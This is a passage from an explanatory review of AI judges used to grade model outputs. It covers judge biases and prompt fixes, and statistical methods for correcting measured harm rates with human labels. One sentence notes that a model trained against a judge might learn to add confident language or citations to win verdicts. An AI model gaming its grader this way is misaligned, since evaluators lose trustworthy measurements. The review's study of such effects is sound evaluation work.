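Another idea is to let the judge call two answers equal, so that it doesn't choose by position when it can't decide. Zarei and colleagues tested four judges with two prompt layouts each, and in six of the eight combinations, adding this option alone made verdicts less consistent when the answers were swapped. Often the judge called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. With the article first in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 called only one of 1,200 pairs equal, but its inconsistency still rose from 53% to 70%.

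Letting the judge call two summaries equal worked better when it also compared them separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and wrote an analysis before choosing. Adding the analysis and the "equal" option cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with using separate criteria alone. But this was largely because the judges abstained. They called 51% to 67% of pairs equal in both orders, and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. A judge that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent but useless, and Zarei and colleagues had no human labels to check whether the "equal" pairs were really equal.

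Position can matter in pointwise grading too, since a rubric lists its scores and criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates the list of scores so that each score appears equally often in each place. With a five-point scale, this takes ten calls per response, which is a lot of calls to make before knowing whether the judge has a position bias.

### Rubrics and reasoning before the verdict

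A rubric lists the criteria the judge should apply. With Soumik's rubric, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then chooses a verdict, which need not follow from the scores. Adding the rubric changed agreement on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, the rubric is very general, and pairwise preference is a vague target. A rubric that defines what counts as a harmful response may improve agreement more, because without one the judge has to guess the labelling standard.

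Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict also takes one call. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 7.2 points on MT-Bench and 13 points on LLMBar, but the other four judges gained at most 2 points on MT-Bench. Some of Claude's improvement may come from declaring fewer ties, since its ties on MT-Bench fell from 98 to 14, and a tie on LLMBar is always wrong. Reasoning also reduced style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the bias remained. Many newer models reason before answering by default, so the instruction may help them less.

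The combined procedure puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt and runs it with the two answers in both orders. It gave the best results on MT-Bench for three judges. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest figure in the study, at about a tenth of a cent per pair. Both gains remained significant after Soumik corrected for testing 20 combinations of judge and procedure. Llama 3.3 70B's gain of 4.5 points was significant only before that correction. No procedure significantly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, although with 400 pairs the test would probably miss improvements smaller than 4 or 5 points.

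The combined prompt improved overall agreement with people, but it also shifted four of the five judges further towards padded answers. One of them, Claude, went from slightly preferring the short version to preferring the long one. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may make longer answers look more thorough. Style bias hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74) and rose slightly for Claude (0.73). An evaluator who adopts this prompt for its better overall agreement could therefore end up with a judge that favours a wordy model more than before.

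### Warning the judge, and having it criticise itself

Yin and colleagues tested two procedures that, unlike those prompts, specify which mistake the judge should avoid. They used three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B) and 500 cases for each of seven biases: position, verbosity, formatting, and favoring answers with academic citations, a confident tone, a positive tone, or a claim that most people prefer them.

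The warning adds a paragraph about one bias to the prompt, so it needs no extra call. Self-criticism takes three calls: one for the first verdict, one for a step-by-step analysis of whether the named bias influenced it, and one for the final decision. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for three of the biases.

| Judge | Misleading feature | Plain | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
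| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fabricated authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fabricated authority | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Fabricated authority | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Length | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Length | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Formatting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
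| Gemma 4 26B | Formatting | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

Self-criticism improved on the plain prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, whose verdicts became slightly less consistent between answer orders. The warning helped greatly against fabricated citations, but it lowered the score in 7 of the 21 combinations, including formatting for all three judges. Those losses were small, at most 1.8 points, and some may be due to chance.

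On fabricated authority, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 cases wrong with the plain prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-criticism only 28. A judge can recognise an error during self-criticism and still keep its verdict, because the critique prompt tells it to check whether it was biased, not whether it was right, and to answer "no" in ambiguous cases. In a typical failure, the judge had preferred an answer citing a fraudulent paper on vaccines and autism. In its critique, it recognised the fraud but concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer addressed the question more directly.

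An evaluator often won't know which bias to name. Yin and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 look for "any systematic bias." Averaged over the seven biases, this general critique kept a little over half of the improvement that came from naming the bias. They describe it as nearly as effective, and it was for position and positive tone, but the gain shrank from 4.6 points to 0.8 for length and from 5.6 to 2.0 for fabricated authority.

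They also tried an outside critic, a small model that other researchers had trained to detect four of the seven biases. On the three biases missing from its training, the critic made verdicts worse in five of nine combinations. The judge does not seem to review its own verdicts more leniently, since telling Claude that the verdict under review came from a different model changed its score by at most 0.8 points.

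All of these tests plant a known bias. For citations, confidence and formatting, Yin and colleagues had a model add the attractive feature to the wrong answer and make the correct answer sound casual, hesitant or plain. Because the feature always appears in the wrong answer, a judge that picked whichever answer had no citations would score 100% on the citation test. The tests show that a judge can resist a feature when it has information that the feature is misleading.

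In ordinary data, a citation or a clear layout may well be a sign of a better answer. The warning about authority raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 11.8 points on pairs where the citation was misleading. If it also lowered accuracy by 3 points on pairs where the cited answer was correct, it would improve overall accuracy only if the citation was misleading in more than about a fifth of the pairs. Yin and colleagues did not measure the warning's effect on pairs where the cited answer was correct. They also checked their answers against facts and arithmetic, so the results may not carry over to judgements of helpfulness or harm.

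The results are most relevant where someone has a reason to add such features deliberately. A model trained to get high scores from a judge might learn to add confident language or references, and a warning or a critique would then be worth using despite its drawbacks. For ordinary responses, an evaluator would first have to test the warning or critique on a random labelled sample.

### Self-preference and judges from another family

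Researchers have tried three ways to separate self-preference from a real difference in quality.

*Beyond the Surface* measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate three other strong models give them by majority vote. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for instance, gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against a Llama model's, while the three reference judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. A comparison with only the Llama model's verdicts, which gave Qwen 50.0%, would have suggested self-preference.

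Small models had much larger scores, up to 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, but that figure may have little to do with self-preference. If the reference judges give a weak model 8% of the wins and the model picks at random, it will give itself about 50%, and its score will be the difference of about 42 points.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare only answers of about equal quality. Two reference models rated answers from 20 models on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average ratings were within 0.25 points. They then subtracted a baseline:

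β = ρ − ρ₀

Here ρ is the share of equal pairs on which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. The baseline ρ₀ is the share of equal pairs by other models on which the judge picks an answer designated in advance in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, +0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, so it tended to prefer other models' answers. Of the 17 models with a significant bias, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured those of other models.

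The baseline can't fully remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to do that as well. Because it counts each pair of outside answers both ways round, it always equals half the share of those pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after their order is swapped. It therefore corrects for unstable verdicts, but if a judge favors long answers and also writes them, ρ rises and the baseline does not. This may not matter much to an evaluator, because the judge's own model benefits either way.

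Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge to measure whether judges favor models from their own family. They used models of two sizes from each of four families, and no judge graded its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available wins, 7.6 points more than the 54.4% the other judges gave them. Comparing that 62.0% with the 46.0% it gave other families' answers on average would have suggested a bias of 16 points. The Yi judge also added 7.6 points, giving Yi answers 49.7% when the other judges gave them 42.1%. Judged only by its own scores, it seemed unbiased, because it gave the other families' answers about the same share. Across the four families, the increase was 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it was 6.7 overall.

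This is the most convincing of the three measurements because an answer's quality is the same whichever model judges it. Two families might still differ in what they value, and the judges' taste might happen to be right. Adding human labels to the analysis did not reduce the effect, but people agreed with each other on only two-thirds of the pairs. Familiarity seems to account for much of the effect. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%.

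Evaluators can prevent a judge from favoring models from its own family by choosing a judge from a family that is not under test. This requires no extra calls. But it doesn't make the verdicts accurate, and the new judge may be weaker or more biased toward certain formatting. If the comparison includes models from every major developer, there may be no unrelated judge. Evaluators can then combine judges from several families, though this also has problems.

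Researchers have tested a few other fixes:

- *Deciding by dimension.* Yang and colleagues had four judges with high self-preference choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Most of this came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, which fell by 70%, to about 0.09. The other three fell by less than a fifth on average.
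- *Reasoning first.* In the same experiment, asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised self-preference slightly.
- *Rewriting the answers.* In *Beyond the Surface*, a third model rewrote both answers in one style. With an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 3.3 to 1.4.

Rewriting is risky in safety work because the evaluator would no longer be grading what the model wrote, and the rewriting model might soften a harmful passage or refuse to repeat it. Yin and colleagues did not include self-preference among the seven biases they studied, so it's unclear whether a warning or self-criticism would reduce it.

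### What is left, and when a better prompt does harm

The best configuration in Soumik's study still disagreed with people on 116 of 400 pairs, partly over what counts as a tie. When Norman and colleagues excluded pairs that people had called ties, their 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons. However, the best judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. People also disagree with one another on such questions, so no prompt could bring agreement to 100%. Where the correct answer is a matter of fact, the remaining errors are the judge's. With the warning, Gemma 4 26B still chose the wrong answer in a quarter of the cases with fabricated citations.

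A prompt can also lower a judge's accuracy. With Soumik's rubric, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 66.5% to 58.5%, and with the combined prompt it fell to 53.5%. The tie rule may account for part of the second drop, but not the first, because the rubric took only one call. Criteria such as completeness and clarity may have lowered accuracy by rewarding the surface qualities that make LLMBar's wrong answers attractive. On MT-Bench, the combined prompt had raised the same judge's agreement by 4.5 points.

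Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, found a similar pattern in prompts for ordinary applications. Stricter instructions about the output format helped two small models extract data. But adding generic rules to the prompt of one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, reduced the number of tests it passed on answering from documents with citations from 26 to 9 out of 30. These were not judging tasks, and 30 cases is a small test, but the result is a reason not to assume that sensible-sounding advice is harmless.

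A prompt change seems most likely to make the judge less accurate when the instruction is general and the task is specific, or when the evaluator tested the prompt on a different kind of data. Almost all of the evidence comes from pairwise grading, whereas safety evaluations often grade single responses. An evaluator who wants to estimate the rate of harmful responses should therefore compare the old and new prompts on labelled single responses. They should measure sensitivity and specificity separately, because a change that makes the judge flag more responses as harmful can raise sensitivity and lower specificity. After any change, the evaluator has to measure both again before using them to correct a rate.

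## Correcting a measured rate with human labels

After an evaluator has chosen a judge and frozen its prompt, the judge's verdicts still contain errors. The evaluator can use a human-labelled sample to correct the measured rate for those errors.

Take again the model that gave 2,000 responses, 200 of them harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flagged 250 responses, a raw rate of 12.5%. The evaluator doesn't know that the true rate is 10%, and has people label 300 responses drawn at random. Suppose this is what they find:

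| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say harmful | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| People say harmless | 15 | 252 | 267 |
| Total | 41 | 259 | 300 |

By chance, the sample contains slightly too many harmful responses (11% instead of 10%) and flagged responses (13.7% instead of 12.5%). The judge flagged 209 of the 1,700 unlabeled responses, or 12.3%. An evaluator could ignore the judge and simply report 11%, so that is the baseline for every correction.

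### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The oldest correction reverses the formula for the raw rate, p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J is Youden's J, or q0 + q1 − 1. Subtracting 1 − q0, the raw rate the judge would report if no response were harmful, and dividing by J gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

With the judge's exact error rates and the raw rate of 12.5%, this is (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75, or 10%.

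The formula comes from medicine, where a screening test sorts people into probably ill and probably healthy. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. An AI judge that flags harmful responses is like a screening test that flags ill people.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from the labelled sample. Here sensitivity is 26/33, or 0.788, and specificity is 252/267, or 0.944. Applying these to the judge's measured rate of 12.3% on the other 1,700 responses gives a corrected estimate of 9.1%.

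The formula fails when J is 0, because its denominator is then 0. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a short teaching paper for epidemiologists by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, points out that no other formula could recover the true rate from such a test, since its raw rate is unrelated to the true rate. The estimator can also return impossible values. If a judge with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.80 flags only 3% of responses, the estimate is −2.7%. Either chance has produced an unusually low raw rate or the error rates are wrong for these responses. Evaluators usually report 0 in such cases, but the negative estimate is also worth reporting as a warning.

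### Why its uncertainty grows as J shrinks

The Rogan-Gladen estimate depends on three estimated numbers, and each adds uncertainty. Let M be the number of responses that only the judge graded, n1 the number that people labelled harmful, and n0 the number they labelled harmless. The variance that Lee and colleagues use is

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/M + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/n0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/n1]/J²

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically lands from the true rate over repeated samples. The J² at the end of the variance formula becomes J in the standard error. The estimator divides every random error in its numerator by J, so a J of 0.75 inflates those errors by a third, a J of 0.5 doubles them, and a J of 0.2 multiplies them by five.

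A random sample of 300 contains 30 harmful responses on average. With that number and the judge's exact error rates, the three terms in the bracket are:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, from 1,700 responses | 0.125 × 0.875/1,700 | 0.000064 |
| Specificity, from 270 harmless responses | 0.9² × 0.95 × 0.05/270 | 0.000143 |
| Sensitivity, from 30 harmful responses | 0.1² × 0.80 × 0.20/30 | 0.000053 |

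They add up to 0.000260. Dividing by 0.75² and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.0215, or 2.15 percentage points. More than half of the sum comes from specificity, even though specificity was estimated from nine times as many labels as sensitivity. False alarms come from the 90% of responses that are harmless, so a small error in the false-alarm rate shifts the corrected rate a lot.

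An evaluator who treated the error rates as known would keep only the first term and report a standard error of 1.07 points, half the correct figure. The mistake would be worse in a medical example from Edwards and colleagues. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, a raw rate of 5.3%. A separate study had checked the test on 221 people with HIV and only 32 without it, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate on only 32 people.

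Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the judged responses and the labelled ones. Before applying the formula, they add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the data for each error rate, and about two flagged and two passed responses to the judged set. Otherwise, a small labelled sample with no errors would make the judge look perfect. For the sample above, the 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 13.8%. This is much wider than the raw rate's interval of 11.1% to 13.9%, but it contains the true rate of 10%.

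In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 judged responses and 200 labelled ones, this interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 true rates they tried. They also shorten the interval by choosing how many labelled examples should have the property and how many should not. This works only if the evaluator can select examples by their true label, for instance from an older collection. In the running example, even the best split of 300 labels would lower the standard error only to about 2.1 points.

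### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed it for any data set in which a machine-learning system has predicted most of the values, and tested it on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology. For a judge, it takes the average verdict and adds the average difference between people and judge on the labelled sample:

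θ = (average verdict on judged responses) + (average of human label − verdict on labelled responses)

Each label or verdict counts as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the example, people labelled 33 of the 300 responses harmful and the judge flagged 41, so the average difference is −8/300, or −2.7 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12.3% − 2.7%, or 9.6%.

This works because the evaluator drew the labelled responses at random, so the judge's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all the responses, whatever causes the errors. The method needs no assumption about how good the judge is, and it applies unchanged to numerical scores. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (Motwani and Witten, 2023) confirmed that PPI's confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should, regardless of the quality of the predictions. It also found that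 an earlier method for the same problem does so only under strong conditions that rarely hold, such as essentially perfect predictions.

A bad judge therefore cannot make a PPI interval invalid, but it can make it wide. The variance is

Var(θ) = p(1 − p)/M + Var(label − verdict)/n

where n is the number of labelled responses. With human labels alone, it would be θ(1 − θ)/n. PPI replaces the variance of the labels with the variance of the judge's errors and adds a little noise from the judged responses. In the example, the judge wrongly flags 4.5% of all responses and misses 2%, so the variance of its errors is 0.064. The variance of the labels is 0.09. The standard error is 1.67 points with PPI and 1.73 with labels alone, so 1,700 extra verdicts have bought almost nothing.

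### Weighting the judge with PPI++

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by letting the data decide how much the judge should count. Their estimator starts from the human labels:

θ = (average human label) + λ·(average verdict on judged responses − average verdict on labelled responses)

The bracket shows whether the labelled sample was typical. In the example, the judge flagged 12.3% of the judged responses but 13.7% of the labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample has too many harmful responses to be typical. The estimate should therefore be lower than the 11% from the human labels, by an amount that depends on the weight λ. At λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge's results and stays at 11%. At λ = 1 it is 11% − 1.4% = 9.6%, the same as plain PPI.

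The formula is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the evaluator can choose the λ that gives the smallest variance. If N is the number of all judged responses, including the labelled ones, the best weight is

λ = (1 − n/N)·Cov(label, verdict)/Var(verdict)

For yes-or-no labels, the fraction at the end is the share of flagged responses that are harmful minus the share of passed responses that are harmful. In the sample these shares are 26/41 and 7/259, so the fraction is 0.607. The factor 1 − n/N is 1 − 300/2,000, or 0.85, so λ is about 0.52. The estimate is 11% − 0.52 × 1.4%, or 10.3%.

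The precision of this estimate depends on the judge only through ρ, the correlation between verdicts and human labels. With the best weight, the variance is

Var(θ) = θ(1 − θ)/n × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

This is the variance from human labels alone, reduced by the factor in square brackets. It is as if the evaluator had more labels than people actually provided. The effective number of labels is

n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

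The same expression follows from the planning formula in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026). For yes-or-no labels, ρ² can be computed from the judge's error rates as J²·θ(1 − θ)/[p(1 − p)]. In the example this is 0.5625 × 0.09/0.109, or about 0.46. With the judge, the 300 human labels therefore give the same precision as 300/(1 − 0.46 × 0.85), or about 495, labels without it, a saving of about 195. The standard error is √(0.09/495), or 1.35 points.

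Judging more responses would save few additional labels. If the judge graded an unlimited number, n/N would fall to 0 and the 300 labels would give the precision of about 560. In Kim's version of this limit, an evaluator needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) human labels to match the precision of n* labels alone. For a target of 200 and a ρ² of 0.7, that minimum is 60, and 2,000 judged responses already reduce the number needed to 65. Extra verdicts from a weak judge help very little. For a target of 100 labels, doubling the judged responses from 200 to 400 reduces the number needed from 95 to 92 when ρ² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 when ρ² is 0.8.

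To plan this way, the evaluator needs to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and will collect too few labels if the estimate is too high. Arawjo's rules of thumb, based on simulations, are that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least about 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By the formula above, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human label is worth 1.67 labels without the judge when ρ² is 0.4, and 1.25 when it is 0.2.

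### The efficient-influence-function estimator

A general statistical theory gives the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach with large samples. The estimator that reaches this minimum is named after the efficient influence function, the central object in the theory. Chen and colleagues derived this estimator for AI judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, and for yes-or-no verdicts it is simple enough to compute by hand.

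The evaluator uses the labelled sample to turn each verdict into a probability that the response is harmful. In the example, 26 of the 41 flagged responses in the sample were harmful, so each flag counts as 0.634 of a harmful response. Seven of the 259 passed responses were harmful, so each pass counts as 0.027. Across all 2,000 responses, the judge flagged 250 and passed 1,750, so the estimated number of harmful responses is 250 × 0.634 + 1,750 × 0.027, or about 206, which is 10.3%.

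This is the same answer that PPI++ gives, because with only two possible verdicts, a single weight can describe how the share of harmful responses changes from one verdict to the other. Chen and colleagues proved that, with the best weight, the two methods are equally precise in large samples.

The methods differ for ratings. If a judge gives scores from 1 to 3, and the average human scores for items in those three categories are 1, 2 and 9, no single weight fits all three. The influence-function estimator can use a separate average for each judge score. In simulations of such cases by Chen and colleagues, every correction method gave valid confidence intervals, but the methods that allowed for a nonlinear relationship between judge and human scores gave the narrowest ones.

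The estimator can also use more than the judge's verdict to predict the human label. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) studied 594,690 steps of mathematical reasoning that GPT-5-mini had rated as sound or unsound, and estimated how soundness depends on features such as the type of step and its position in the solution. With 200 expert labels, a method that used these features as well as the ratings was more accurate than PPI. Its typical error was also about a seventh of the error from expert labels alone, but its advantage over expert labels alone disappeared above about 1,000 labels. The study estimated regression coefficients, which is harder than estimating one rate, so the gain would probably be smaller for a single rate, such as the share of harmful responses.

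### Why a valid correction can be worse than no judge

The next table compares the methods' standard errors, in percentage points, for the judge in the example and for one whose specificity is 0.90 instead of 0.95. Both judges have a sensitivity of 0.80, and the true rate is 10%.

| Method | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.15 | 2.88 |
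| PPI | 1.67 | 2.08 |
| PPI++ | 1.35 | 1.48 |

All four methods are valid in the sense that, with enough data, their estimates centre on the true rate and their intervals contain it as often as they should. But the Rogan-Gladen correction with the first judge and plain PPI with the second are both less precise than using the human labels alone.

Rogan-Gladen does badly here because it uses the 300 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use their direct evidence about the true rate, the 11% of a random sample that was harmful. Instead, it relies on the raw rate for the level of harm and divides the accumulated noise by J. Even with unlimited verdicts, its standard error would be 1.87 points, still larger than the standard error from the labels alone.

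Part of the problem is that the variance formula assumes the two sets of responses are separate. If the evaluator computes the raw rate from all 2,000 responses, including the labelled ones, some of the random errors cancel. The actual standard error of Rogan-Gladen then falls to about 1.85 points, which is still larger than the standard error from the human labels alone. For plain PPI, it falls to 1.51.

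Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which Rogan-Gladen beats using the same number of human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. For large samples, the condition simplifies to a ρ² of at least one half, and the judge in the example falls just short. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 0.85, the correction doesn't beat human labels alone at any true rate. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of response, the correction does better only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, which excludes many safety measurements.

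PPI++ avoids this because its weight can shrink to 0. With the second judge, λ falls to about 0.38, and the labels are still worth about 408. But this protection is reliable only in large samples, because a small number of labels gives a poor estimate of the weight. Xu and Sun (2026) also say in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that the improvement from PPI++ is often small or negligible in practice. One reason they give is that a predictor can be informative about some items and misleading about others. The two effects can cancel in the overall correlation, and PPI++ then sets λ near 0 and ignores the useful predictions along with the misleading ones. Xu and Sun propose using the predictions only where they help.

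### What the proofs and experiments found

Chen and colleagues proved that the order in the table holds generally for yes-or-no labels and large samples. The influence-function estimator and PPI++ with the best weight are the most precise, followed by plain PPI and then Rogan-Gladen. Plain PPI and Rogan-Gladen tie only if the judge is perfect. Fitting the true rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood matches the two most precise estimators. The proof assumes that the judge is better than chance and that people label a random subset of the responses.

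They then simulated 2,000 responses at true rates from 10% to 90%, with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8 and with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ and the influence-function estimator typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI. When both were 0.6, so that J was only 0.2, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of the best methods. With 20 labels, its estimates were also noticeably biased, because dividing by a poorly estimated J distorts the average as well as the spread.

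The judges in these simulations were weak, with J never above 0.6, and Rogan-Gladen performs worst with weak judges. It did little better in tests on real preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Chen and colleagues took three pairs of models, each with 414 to 494 human votes, revealed 10% of the votes, and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The table gives the average width of the 90% intervals for the share of votes won by Claude Opus 4.

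| Method | Width of interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++, influence-function estimator, maximum likelihood | 27–30 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. The better methods did not help much either, since by a standard calculation the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. The estimated J of these judges was between 0.14 and 0.46, which implies a ρ² of about 0.2 at best. By Arawjo's rule, most of them were too poor to use. Strangers' votes on which answer is better are hard to predict, and a judge may do much better on a question with clearer criteria.

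Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on Chatbot Arena with other judges. Their correction removed most of the bias from the win rates of six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But none of the seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of answers to instructions, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Both groups' results suggest checking ρ² on the labelled sample before deciding whether to use the judge.

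The Rogan-Gladen method can also correct a whole distribution of ratings. The evaluator replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each rating to responses with each true rating, and inverts that table. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-point scale from "strong reject" to "strong accept", with a judge that avoided extreme ratings. In the simulation, 250 papers deserved a "weak accept". The judge counted 312, and the correction, using 200 labelled papers, reduced the estimate to 265. It also raised the standard error over repeated simulations from 2.4 to 11.8 papers. With more categories, the evaluator must also estimate more error rates from the same labels.

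### When the labels come from somewhere else

Rogan-Gladen is provably the least precise correction, but Lee and colleagues recommend it because evaluators often reuse a labelled sample. People label a set of responses once, and the judge then grades new batches for months, while the true rate changes from batch to batch.

Suppose people labelled 300 responses from an older version of the model, of which 30% were harmful. The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as before, so it flagged 27.5% of them. On 1,700 responses from the new version, whose true rate is 10%, it flags 12.5%. Ignoring random error, the methods give these results:

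| Method | Calculation | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels alone | 30% | 30% |
| Rogan-Gladen | (12.5% − 5%)/0.75 | 10% |
| PPI | 12.5% + (30% − 27.5%) | 15% |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.67) | 30% + 0.67 × (12.5% − 27.5%) | 20% |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is exactly right. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets, but that average depends on the mix of harmful and harmless responses. The judge's rate was too low on the old responses, where misses outnumbered false alarms, but it is too high on the new ones, so PPI raises the estimate when it should lower it. PPI++ does even worse because it gives more weight to the old labels, which are for a different model's responses.

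Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They held the true rate at 50% among the judged responses and varied it from 25% to 75% among the labelled ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased, but the other corrections were biased whenever the two rates differed.

The advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, which may not be true when the responses come from a different model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change the error rates. They suggest estimating error rates separately for different groups, such as long and short responses, and combining the corrected results.

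The two papers therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest. If people labelled a random sample of the responses being measured, PPI++ or the influence-function estimator is more precise and doesn't depend on the judge's error rates being stable. If the labels come from other responses, where the true rate may differ, those methods are biased, and Rogan-Gladen is the better choice if there is good reason to think the judge errs at the same rates on both sets.

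### A correction in use

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) needed the Rogan-Gladen correction for their study of scientific peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and split the reviews into single criticisms. To measure how often two reviewers of a paper make the same criticism, they had to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. This was too many for people to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

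They tested the judge on 164 pairs with known labels. It recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones, giving a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The correction is then

θ = (p − 0.032)/0.840

The next table gives the share of matching pairs before and after correction for criticisms by different reviewers.

| Reviewers compared | Raw rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
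|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A person and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction barely changes the match rate between two AI models, because at a true rate of about 20% this judge's misses and false alarms cancel out. Between two people, it removes almost half of the apparent matches. AI reviewers repeat each other about three and a half times as often as people do according to the raw rates, and about six times as often after correction. Kim and colleagues report the corrected figure.

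Their intervals account for both sources of uncertainty by simulation instead of a formula. They redrew the 82 papers at random 10,000 times. Each time, they also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small labelled set, then applied the correction. The interval for two people reaches 0 because the correction depends on three false alarms among 94 pairs. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% with one false alarm and 0 with six. The sixfold ratio is therefore much less certain than the finding that AI reviewers overlap more.

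PPI would have been a mistake with these labels. The researchers had chosen pairs that scientists' comments helped them classify, so 43% of the labelled pairs matched, far more than in the full data. The judge reported slightly too few matches on that set, so PPI would have raised the match rate for two people from 6.0% to 9.7%. Rogan-Gladen can correct for the different mix, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for all types of pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs of criticisms by two people, and Kim and colleagues call the assumption that the error rates also apply to such pairs plausible but untested.

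## Adjusting scores for length, leniency and other measured features

The corrections described so far remove a judge's average error, whatever its cause. An evaluator who suspects a particular cause, such as a preference for long answers, can instead estimate how strongly a feature like length affects the verdicts and subtract its effect. Some of these adjustments need no human labels, but those depend on an assumption about whether the feature is related to quality.

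### Length-controlled win rates

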